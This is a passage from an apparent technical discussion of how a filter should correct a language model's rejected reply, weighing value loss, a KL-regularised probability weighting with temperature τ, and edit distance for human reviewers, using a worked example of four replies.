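Minimizing value loss requires estimates accurate enough to pick the best reply. The reply with the highest estimate is certain to be the best when it leads the next one by more than twice the largest possible error in each estimate. C leads B by 3, so errors of less than 1.5 don't change which reply is chosen. A designer who only partly trusts the estimates can combine them with KL divergence by giving each allowed reply a probability proportional to p(y)exp(V(y)/τ), where V is the estimated value. A large τ gives nearly the conditioned distribution, and a small τ nearly always gives C. With τ = 2, the probabilities of B, C and D are 0.35, 0.64 and 0.01. The expected value is 7.87, almost as high as for replacing A with C, and the KL divergence is lower, at 1.28 nats.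 However, the filter then has to reject most of the model's drafts of D, even though D is allowed.

Edit distance is useful when a person has to review the change by comparing the correction with the original, as a programmer does when checking a patch. For the four replies, the reviewer would check an average of seven changed words per intervention with conditioning, five with C and one with D. But the person who asked the question never sees A, and gains nothing from a reply that resembles it.

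Before minimising edits, a designer should check whether small edits to the text can change its meaning. One way is to make single edits to some typical outputs and have people or a trusted model score the results. If some of these edits remove most of the available value, as deleting the phone number does, the filter also needs a minimum standard of meaning or usefulness. For example, if a reply must be worth at least 5, the nearest one to A is C.
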